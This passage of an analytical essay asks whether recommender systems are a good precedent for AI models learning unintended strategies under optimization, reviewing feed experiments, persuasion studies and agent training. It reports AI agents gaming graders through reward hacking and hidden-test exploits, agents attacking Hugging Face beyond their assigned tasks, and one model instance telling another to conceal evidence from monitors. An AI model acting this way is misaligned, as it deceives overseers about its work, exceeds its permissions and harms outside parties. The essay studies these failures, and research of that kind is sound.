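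The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed, since the experiment randomized only the feed they were assigned to. The algorithm was the default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. People who had opted out of the default may respond more strongly to the algorithm than those who had kept it.

The results on X also don't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Those posts might have drawn more reactions. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that platforms' effects may differ partly because their owners have different objectives. They cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation. The cause matters for the recommender precedent because a political tilt that an owner wanted would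 show that ranking can influence people, but not that tuning for a metric produced the influence.

A feed can also change how people feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down as participants' feeds loaded. This altered affective polarization, which switching on X's own algorithm for seven weeks had not done. The two results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to arouse hostility, whereas X's algorithm changed many things at once. Their experiment shows that reordering a feed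 can influence people, but not how much ordinary tuning for engagement influences them in this way.

The evidence is weaker for other recommenders. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of YouTube and Google search found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people mostly see what they already agree with.

Claims about wellbeing mostly concern social media as a whole, not ranking. Researchers have found consistent correlations between social media use and poor body image or low wellbeing. Others have compared places or groups that gained access to the internet or social media at different times, and have linked that access with hate crimes, lower trust and support for populists. But social media also brought contact with strangers, notifications and the reshare button, and these studies cannot separate the effects of those features from the effects of ranking. In their experiment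 on X, Gauthier and colleagues isolated the feed and found no significant effect on wellbeing.

American families, school districts and state governments have also sued social media companies over features they call addictive. In a typical injury case, a verdict against a company means jurors thought it more likely than not that the company broke a legal duty and thereby harmed the plaintiff. The verdict isn't an estimate of the average effect on users, and it may not separate the effects of ranking from those of autoplay, notifications or endless scrolling. A verdict for the company may mean only that one plaintiff failed to prove one injury.

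A finding of addictive design would not by itself support the recommender precedent either, because jurors who conclude that executives set out to make a product habit-forming have found that it did what its makers intended. The internal documents disclosed at trial could be more useful than the verdict if they show which versions a company tested, what it measured and why it kept the one it did.

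### What trials of individuals can miss

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that short trials on individuals cannot show what social media does to a society.

One argument is that removing a recommender may not undo its effects. Suppose researchers took long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, off it for a week. The users would keep nearly all their fluency, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone whose views formed over ten years on Facebook may not lose them after three months on a chronological feed. The asymmetry on X is what we would expect if this argument is right, and the accounts that people kept following are a plausible cause.

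Trials can also miss harm because the people in them influence each other. A user on a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through their algorithmic feeds and shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether heavy demand causes blackouts by increasing the load on a few substations. If the grid can absorb the extra load, nothing happens, and if it can't, the blackout hits the control substations too, so the two groups look alike either way. Avoiding this would require randomizing whole networks of friends and relatives together, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no trial that has done so.

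The size of the experiments also limits which effects a null result can rule out. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect changes in affective polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Boxell and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, estimate that affective polarization in the United States rose by 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year. If Facebook's ranking had caused that whole rise, and removing it reversed the effect at the same pace, three months without it would have lowered polarization by less than 0.01 standard deviations, which the experiment would almost certainly have missed.

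Ranking cannot have caused the whole rise in affective polarization, which began more than two decades before Facebook existed. Boxell and colleagues also found that affective polarization fell in some other countries where people use social media too. The calculation shows only that a null result over three months is compatible with a considerable effect over many years.

Simulations are one way to study effects on a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and another determines whether the user retweets them. The researchers fitted six parameters to each month's retweets, then simulated a switch to a chronological feed and two measures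 aimed at users' behaviour: warnings about manipulation techniques and prompts to think about accuracy.

All three measures reduced engagement. The two aimed at behaviour barely changed segregation, meaning how little the audiences of different accounts overlap. The chronological feed reduced segregation in every month when all users had it, and spread users' attention over more accounts. Guess and colleagues similarly found that a chronological feed showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Segregation is a property of the whole network, so a trial that surveys individuals about their attitudes would not measure it.

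The model is still far from direct evidence. Its recommender shows users what similar users have retweeted, so replacing it with a chronological feed can be expected to reduce segregation somewhat. The researchers inferred what people saw from what they retweeted. They also treated the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so the model omits any change in what those accounts would post under a different ranking. It tracked real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, and systematically overestimated the level.

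This adaptation by people who post may be one of the slow effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found incivility among US politicians on Twitter rose by 23%, partly because uncivil tweets got more positive feedback. Anyone who follows politics could be exposed to that incivility, including people in a trial's control group and people without an account.

The reply from complexity is therefore reasonable, but it supports the claim that recommenders cause harm more than the claim that they optimize. Companies' A/B tests, like the researchers' trials, can miss effects that reach both groups. As Narayanan observed in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a harm that reaches everyone need not drive more people away from the new version than from the old one. Similarly, if a version raises engagement by changing the whole network, engagement rises in both groups and the test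 doesn't attribute the increase to that version. Large effects on society, if they exist, are therefore more likely to be side effects of ranking than strategies found through tuning.

A company can detect slow effects on individuals if it tests for long enough. Facebook detected such effects in a year-long experiment on notifications.

### Whether users became more predictable

Russell's claim is true only if ranking changed what people want, the change made their reactions easier to predict, and training or testing favoured that ranking because of the change. Showing that feeds influence people is not enough to establish all three.

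There are reasons to doubt that recommenders were making people more predictable by changing their tastes on a large scale. Changing a person's tastes is hard, and a recommender can usually gain more by finding something the person already likes. Engagement rates are below 1% on most platforms, which leaves plenty of room to improve by guessing better. Any small gain from greater predictability would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in people's clicks.

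A recommender can also influence people's later clicks by informing them. A woman who likes old films may not know that a channel about silent cinema exists. If YouTube recommends it, she may watch every new video on it, which makes her behaviour easier for YouTube to predict. Her tastes are the same, but she has found a new way to satisfy them. Some of the lasting effect on X could be of this kind, since people found accounts through the algorithm and kept following them. But their opinions also moved, so learning which accounts exist probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

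The X results don't fit the rest of Russell's account well. If an algorithm pushed people towards the nearer extreme to make them easier to predict, one would expect people on the left to move left, people on the right to move right, and hostility between them to grow. Gauthier and colleagues instead found an average shift in one direction and precisely estimated null effects on affective polarization. Seven weeks may be too short for the process Russell describes, but it was long enough to change opinions about Ukraine.

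*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) describes a longer experiment, which Twitter had maintained since June 2016. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group and 4% to a group with algorithmic recommendations, and kept each account in its group for as long as the account existed. Twitter used the trial to see which politicians' posts the algorithm spread, but the same design could test whether the algorithm makes people more predictable. Researchers could show both groups the same random selection of posts for a week and check whether a single model predicted the algorithmic group's clicks more accurately. The model would need equally long histories for both groups, because people on a more engaging feed produce more data.

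Even a positive result would establish only the first two conditions. People might become more predictable because they had settled into habits, even if those habits did not benefit the ranking that produced them. To establish the third condition, researchers would need to know how Twitter trained the algorithm and which other versions it rejected. The simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans could test that condition because the researchers controlled the training.

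Shah disagreed with Vendrov and Nixon about this step too. One of them replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, could carry out complex and novel sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought that most systems trained this way were better understood as repeating what had worked before, with a few possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. If he is right, an elaborate plan to change a user is unlikely, but the recommender precedent only requires systems to repeat routines that tuning rewarded.

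### Optimization with and without harm

Harm and optimization can each occur without the other. A chronological feed doesn't optimize for engagement or anything else about the user, yet on Facebook it showed people considerably more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did. If that content misled them, the feed did harm without optimizing. Gauci and colleagues trained Facebook's notification software to raise activity over weeks. Activity rose, but there is no evidence that people were worse off.

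Narayanan gives an example closer to emergent optimization. Some online ads show earwax, toenail fungus or other disgusting things. He thinks the cause is almost certainly software that optimizes for clicks, combined with advertisers who have learned to exploit it. People click on so few ads that if one in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software counts the ad as a success. It doesn't count the people who leave the page in disgust. Nobody needs to have specified that fungus would attract clicks, and the harm to each viewer is a moment's revulsion, which no survey of political attitudes would detect.

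Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula is a more serious case. The company intended it to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. In 2019 it realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan thinks the change worked against its purpose because posts that provoked outrage drew the comments and reshares that the formula rewarded. He adds that cutting the weight on reshares in 2020 may also have backfired, since the weight on comments stayed high and divisive posts attract comments. The engineers who chose the formula had not set out to promote outrage. Part of the effect came through publishers, who posted what the formula rewarded.

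The weak evidence of harm therefore affects the recommender precedent in two ways. It lowers the stakes, because a critic can fairly say that after a decade of tuning on billions of people, large experiments struggle to detect effects on individual beliefs. It also removes a common argument for premise 2, the claim that tuning made recommenders act on users to raise a metric. That argument infers from polarized or unhappy users that an algorithm must have made them so to get their clicks. Premise 2 could still be true, because a recommender could raise a metric by acting on its users without changing their politics or wellbeing.

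There is good evidence for a narrower version of premise 2, in which tuning led recommenders to exploit reactions people already had, such as curiosity, disgust and anger, in ways their engineers had not specified and sometimes did not want. YouTube's clickbait thumbnails before 2012 also fit this version. The evidence does not establish Russell's stronger version, in which recommenders changed people to get more clicks from them later. Simulations show that this is possible in principle, but no field experiment described here shows that it happened.

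Only the narrower claim, that recommenders find what already brings people back, is a safe premise for arguments about assistants. It gives reason to expect that an assistant tuned for return visits will do the same, and what it finds might be good answers, flattery or both. Predicting that assistants will fundamentally change their users would require evidence from assistants themselves.

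## Ranking a list compared with open-ended language and tool use

An assistant's action space, the set of outputs it can choose from, is larger than a recommender's. "Larger" can refer to size (how many outputs are possible), expressiveness (what an output can communicate to its recipient), or reach (what an output can change outside the screen). Size gives the most striking numbers but is the least relevant to emergent optimization.

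### Size

Suppose a recommender fills 10 places from 1,000 candidates. It has 1,000 options for the first place, 999 for the second and so on down to 991, which makes about 10³⁰ ordered lists. An assistant writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it chooses each of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 50,000³⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 10¹⁴¹⁰.

The second number is vastly larger, but a program that printed 300 tokens at random would have the same action space and could not persuade anyone of anything. Recommenders also have too many options to search exhaustively. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on YouTube, which then had on the order of 10⁸ videos, enough for about 10⁸⁰ lists of ten. There are about as many possible 17-token replies, but one of them can tell someone that her visa expires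 on Friday and that she should fill in the form tonight, which no list of videos can do.

A large action space makes optimization harder. Ie and colleagues explain that a recommender cannot try every list even once, that what it learns about one list may not apply to another, and that it has only tens of milliseconds to find a good list. Engineers at YouTube addressed these difficulties by simplifying the problem.

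In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to software that picks candidates from millions of videos. They assumed that a user interacts with at most one video on a page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others shown. The software then needs only one probability per video, and fills the page by sampling from those probabilities. Ordinary training put nearly all the probability on the single best video, which doesn't help much in filling a page. Their correction stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page. In a live test, it raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

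Ie and colleagues made similar assumptions in a method called SlateQ, which splits the long-term value of a list into the values of its items:

value of list = sum over items of [P(user picks the item from this list) × long-term value of the item once picked]

Suppose a page offers a comedy clip and a lecture. The user picks the clip with probability 0.3, which leads to 10 minutes of viewing now and later, and the lecture with probability 0.1, which leads to 40 minutes. If picking neither is worth nothing, the page is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7 minutes. SlateQ learns one value per video instead of one per list. In a simulation, a method that learned a separate value for each of 1,140 lists took about six times as long to train. In a three-week test on YouTube, people whose videos were ranked by SlateQ had longer sessions than people whose videos were ranked by the existing system, which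 used immediate engagement.

Both methods simplify the problem by assuming that videos the user doesn't pick have no effect on her, so neither could learn that a row of alarming thumbnails brings worried people back an hour later even if they clicked none of them. But SlateQ can learn that watching one video makes someone more likely to watch others, which is the mechanism Russell had in mind when he claimed that recommenders change their users.

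### Expressiveness

A recommender can only show the user items and suggest that she might like them. An assistant can ask what she wants, give reasons, answer her objections and bring up something she mentioned last week. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender had to work out which political side a user was on from her clicks. An assistant could ask, or the user might mention it in her first message.

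Open-ended language gives an assistant more ways to influence a user, whether or not the text it generates is more persuasive than text a recommender selects. It also gives the assistant more ways to help her. For example, the assistant can admit that it is unsure of an answer, and she can tell it that she wanted something shorter. These options do not determine what the assistant uses them for.

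### Reach

A recommender's action ends when it displays the list, and a person has to do anything that follows. Even a Facebook notification has little effect until someone taps it. An assistant with tools can edit files, run programs, send messages or place orders before anyone has read what it wrote.

An assistant that uses tools may also be able to tamper with the measure of its own performance. A ranker can raise clicks only by getting people to click. It has no way to write false clicks into the log, so its engineers don't need to guard against that. A coding agent, an assistant that writes and runs software over many steps, may work on the same computer as the tests that grade it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, shows how much protection such tests need. The grader rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read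 the expected answers or write to the reward file. If the program fails to build or some tests don't run, the agent gets no reward for that step. Some of the official tests are public, so the researchers added altered versions whose answers the agent had never seen. They also attacked their own graders to look for gaps.

### Training on whole tasks

Reach matters more because developers now train assistants on long tasks and reward them for success. *T1* (2026) describes an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning on the results of commands it ran, with more than 300 rounds of tool use on some tasks. Each task has an instruction, a simulated computer and a hidden program that checks the outcome. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends on the finished attempt, and the intermediate steps get no direct supervision.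 This kind of training reinforces whatever steps led to success, including ones nobody had thought of.

Success on a long task may be too rare to learn from, so some researchers also reward partial progress. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 training tasks with such rewards in seven domains, and report that this made otherwise intractable tasks trainable.

Developers can copy and reset the computer on which a coding agent works, so the agent can fail thousands of times without bothering anyone. Its training can therefore search a much wider range of strategies than a company's A/B tests can. Recommenders have little that compares with this. Some learn from more than the next click, and Chen and colleagues counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. But they found that they could not simulate users realistically, so they could only discover how someone would react to an untried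 recommendation by showing it to a real person. Their software learned mostly from records of what earlier recommenders had done. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a newer recommender with the same restriction.

Such a wide search can encourage reward hacking, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, calls reward hacking the common failure in this kind of training. It adds that the bottleneck is often checking what an agent did rather than the agent's ability.

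In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. In one case the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

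When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, its usual method, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The evaluation shows that a highly capable model will sometimes raise its score by means its testers had tried to rule out, though it doesn't show which part of training caused the cheating.

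Agents may take shortcuts partly because they require less work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which sets programming tasks that take agents hours, attempts to exploit the grader used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one agent tried to cheat. None of the exploits earned any reward, so a well-built grader can keep cheating from being rewarded even when agents keep trying.

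### Rules in words

Assistants also have features that should make them easier to control than recommenders. For example, a developer can tell an assistant what not to do by writing a sentence, whereas Facebook had to train a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world" before it could show fewer of them.

Such sentences have some effect. METR believes that the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. But the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get round restrictions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

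A written instruction is also a weaker control than the ones recommender engineers use. If engineers delete a post from the list of candidates, the ranker cannot show it. An assistant follows an instruction only as reliably as its training has taught it to. Withholding a permission, such as the right to send email, is closer to deleting a post, but it also makes the assistant less useful.

### The penalty for drift

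Another control applies during training. When developers train an assistant against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the version that existed before this stage of training began. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an assistant trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Training therefore maximises

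average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

The effect depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 1% of its replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores flattering replies one point higher than honest ones. The best trade-off under the formula then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/β). Flattery rises to about 2.7% of replies if β is 1, and to about 60% if β is 0.2.

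*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. A strict penalty will keep a rare fault rare, but it also holds back improvements and does nothing about a fault already common in the reference model.

Developers do not always use the penalty. The "Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation" experiments set β to zero, following other recent work on training agents. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. These are research projects, and the largest companies may train differently, but it isn't safe to assume that a penalty for drift protects every assistant.

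Recommenders have even less protection of this kind. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that keep each update close to the previous version, because the available videos and users' behaviour change too quickly. They did cap the weight of any one recorded action in training, and viewing time fell by 0.52% when they relaxed the cap. Assistants have a modest advantage here, though it is smallest in the long-task training where reward hacking is a particular concern.

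### Reading what the system writes

A ranker produces a list and a set of scores but no reasons for them. Many assistants write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought, and investigators can read it. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported the behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since penalising a model for what it writes there gives it more reason to conceal its intentions.

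If later models suddenly showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that the models had learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved one instance of the model telling another to conceal evidence.

The amount of text is another difficulty. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Coding agents can write more code than any developer can review, so in practice people rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (2026) examined whether this trust is justified by giving agents tests of individual features and withholding tests that combine those features as a real user would. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has probably built something just to satisfy the visible tests. One agent's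 "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Language models can do some of the reading. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), one monitors coding agents during training and lowers the reward for successes that seem to depend on a shortcut. The researchers had already closed known loopholes in the tasks, and attempts that tampered with the evaluation software succeeded about 41% of the time, about 18.5 percentage points less often than attempts overall. METR's worry still applies, however, because penalising the shortcuts the monitor catches may favour those it misses.

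Reading an assistant's output is also a poor way to detect small influences on users. Suppose an assistant learned to end its answers with a question, and this made people 1% more likely to send another message. Each conversation would look innocent, and there may be no plan to read, as there could be if the assistant intended to tamper with a test, because training can favour a habit without the assistant planning it. The effect would show up only in counts across many users, which is also how a company would discover a recommender's effects.

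### Assigned goals

The most serious objection is that much of what looks like optimization in assistants is pursuit of an assigned goal. If someone asks an agent to find the cheapest flight and it compares 40 airlines, it is pursuing that person's goal. An agent that cheats to pass a coding test is also raising a score that its developers trained it to raise, although they didn't specify the cheating. Like the simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, reward hacking therefore supports only the weaker version of the recommender precedent.

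*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the full definition of emergent optimization. The researchers built a number puzzle that a model can either solve or pretend to solve by tampering with the test, so they could compare the score with the correct answer. Models that learned to cheat on the puzzle also exploited other coding benchmarks, though nobody had explicitly trained them to exploit those. The example is still borderline, because those benchmarks also measured success at coding, which developers want such models to achieve.

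None of this involves influencing a user to keep her coming back. An agent that tampers with a test has exploited a computer, which is not evidence that assistants manipulate people. The objection therefore excludes most of the evidence about coding agents from the narrow argument about users. That evidence still shows that systems trained on results find methods their developers did not foresee. Assistants are better examples of this than recommenders, so recommenders are no longer needed to establish it.

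### A language model that tunes a recommender

Companies have begun to combine recommenders and assistants, which the comparison so far treats as separate. In *CORAL*, the Meta system that automates part of the outer loop, a general-purpose language model adjusts a live recommender every three days. On a video service, candidate videos come from several sources, each with a share of a fixed budget. The model reads how many of each source's videos people watch, reviews its last three rounds of decisions and their results, and proposes a larger or smaller share for each source. It must output a short reason for every change and its level of confidence.

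The model's first proposal had little effect, and its second overcorrected. After several more cycles, it found a budget split that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in an A/B test on millions of users. Varying the split by group raised sessions by 0.23% among new users the service knew little about. On another service, the model cut computing costs by millions of dollars a year without a measurable fall in engagement.

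This system has a large action space in some of the three senses but not in others. The language model can write anything, but the software accepts only a number within a fixed range for each source. Users never see what the model writes, but its decisions affect what millions of people watch, so it has far more reach than an ordinary chat with one person.

Meta instructs the model to stay within its computing budget but enforces the limit with a separate program, which changes any proposal that would overspend. None of the model's tools lets it alter the A/B test results. People supervise the system for now, though Meta expects automatic limits to replace them gradually. The budget protects Meta's computers, but nothing in the published design measures whether people are better off for watching more. Meta also chose engagement as the system's goal, so the gains in engagement are not emergent.

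### The effect on pressure, means and correction

The clearest effect of an assistant's wider range of actions is to give it more ways to change a metric. Open-ended language lets every assistant influence people in ways a ranked list cannot, and tools let some assistants change a metric without influencing anyone. A chatbot without tools has only language, so findings about coding agents do not automatically apply to it.

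What an assistant is pushed to do depends on what its training rewards. Training on long tasks optimizes more strongly than any training most rankers undergo, but it rewards passing tests and doesn't by itself encourage an assistant to prolong a conversation. If developers also rewarded return visits, the same methods could find ways to bring people back, with far more options than a feed offers. Whether developers do this depends on the feedback they collect and how they earn money.

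The effect on correction is mixed. Where a task has a checkable result, developers can keep some tests hidden from the agent, restrict its permissions and monitor its steps, and *SWE-Marathon* suggests that these precautions can work. They help less with influence on users, because a hidden test for conversations would need to measure whether the person was better off afterwards. Recommender companies had no easy way to measure that, so they settled for engagement.

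## Selecting other people's content compared with generating it

A recommender can show only what other people have made. If nobody has filmed a guide to repairing a particular boiler, YouTube has none to recommend, even if its software predicts that someone would watch one. An assistant can write the guide on request. But the people who make content for a recommender also add to its power, because they notice what the ranking favours and make more of it.

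### How ranking changes supply

A recommender can damage its own supply of content. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) illustrates this with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator's work, three prefer the second's, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves. If the recommender sends everyone to their favourite, the second creator gets only three users and leaves, so those three can only be shown the first creator's work from then on. If the recommender had sent her one of the other five who was nearly indifferent between the two, both creators would have stayed. The three users who prefer her work would have gained a lot, at a small loss to the user who was redirected.

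In this example, the recommender's influence on the world lowers its users' later satisfaction, and probably later clicks too. This side effect works against the metric, which is the opposite of emergent optimization.

The example treats each creator's work as fixed, but real creators change what they make. Suppose a platform ranks posts by comments, 10% of its posts are divisive, and a divisive post draws twice as many comments as a calm one. Suppose also that creators copy what works, so that each kind's share of next month's posts equals its share of this month's comments. The odds that a post is divisive double every month, from 1 to 9 at the start to 16 to 9 after four months. At that point 64% of posts are divisive, even though the ranking formula hasn't changed. Real creators adapt less neatly, and many don't care about comments, but the rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter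 came partly from this kind of adaptation.

Creators do this searching with limited information. Boutilier and colleagues note that a platform has detailed models of users' tastes, which can to some extent predict how users would react to things nobody has made yet. Creators know much less about the audience but more about their own skills. They may also want something other than the largest possible audience, such as steady traffic or a varied following.

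Creators also adapt largely outside the company's outer loop. An A/B test that changes the ranking for 1% of users gives a creator almost no reason to post differently, so most of the response comes after the company has released the new version to everyone. The company therefore could not have used the test to select a version for that response. Some of what premise 2 of the recommender precedent attributes to tuning is actually the creators' work.

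### Trial and error inside the model

When training an assistant, the developer can privately do some of the same kind of trial and error that creators do publicly for a recommender.

Meta described a small example in July 2026, when it released Muse Image, an image generator that revises its own pictures. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* quotes the company as saying that it did not design this behaviour, which emerged in reinforcement learning because revised images were better and earned more reward. Meta wanted better images, so training produced a method it had not specified for a goal it had set. Still, the example shows that a generator can discover working methods that a human artist would otherwise have had to supply.

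A generator can also fit its output to one person. A creator makes one video for a million viewers, and a recommender can only choose which existing video best suits each of them. An assistant can write something new for each user and change its approach when she objects.

Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched a reader's psychological profile, and a larger set of experiments in which personalisation had only small effects and factual detail had much larger ones. Replying to a user's objection differs somewhat from matching her profile, because an assistant can do it without already knowing anything about her.

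### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well generated text can influence people. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

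The table gives the change in agreement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

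The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

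In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In a follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who uses an assistant every day might hear the same argument many times, but the study did not test whether repetition makes the effect last.

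The study compares AI with people, not generation with selection. A recommender can also deliver many facts by showing someone a long article. To isolate the advantage of writing new text, researchers would need another group to read the most suitable existing articles on the same proposal.

### Being able to persuade and tending to

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade by providing information. The results therefore show that models can persuade this way, but not that an assistant will do so when nobody has asked it to.

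Conversations with AI also ran longer than those with the coached debaters (about 6.5 turns compared with 4.7), even when the AI wrote at human speed. This is the closest the study comes to a finding about engagement, but it is hard to interpret because participants could end a conversation early and the software ended it if either side was silent for four minutes.

To test whether an assistant tends to steer users towards beliefs that bring them back, developers would need to train two versions, one of them partly on return visits, and instruct neither to persuade. If the version trained on return visits steered more people towards such beliefs, that would be evidence of emergent optimization. A change in users' opinions would not be enough, because the influence may be accidental. Hackenburg and colleagues note that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views.

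### Feeds of generated video

Some products generate content and still depend on creators. Vibes, a feed Meta launched in September 2025, shows only AI-generated video, but users make every clip or remix someone else's with Meta's tools, as Kumari (2026) explains in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta said early use was strong but gave no figures.

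OpenAI's Sora app, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), had a similar design. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), it was an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok and YouTube.

In both apps people decide what to make and what to post, so many independent optimizers still supply the feed. Generation makes each attempt easier, and remixing lets users copy a successful clip and vary it, so these apps probably speed up creators' trial and error. To replace the creators, the software would have to generate the ideas for clips as well as render them.

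Sora also showed that generating content can be expensive. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, and that users spent an estimated $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime. Forbes estimated that generating the videos could cost up to $15 million a day, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, and the timing is hard to ignore*. At that rate, everything users spent in the app would have paid for less than four hours of video generation. The head of Sora had called its economics "completely unsustainable".

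OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the date outside developers would lose access, according to its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a spokesperson gave focus and the demand for computing power as reasons. The closure may not be final, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company has considered bringing Sora back.

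Creators bear most of the cost of production on a video platform, whereas a company that generates video pays for every attempt, including the ones nobody watches. That expense limits how widely the company can search for what holds people's attention. Text costs far less to generate, which makes the limit much looser, so Sora's failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

### Advertisers and publishers behind an assistant

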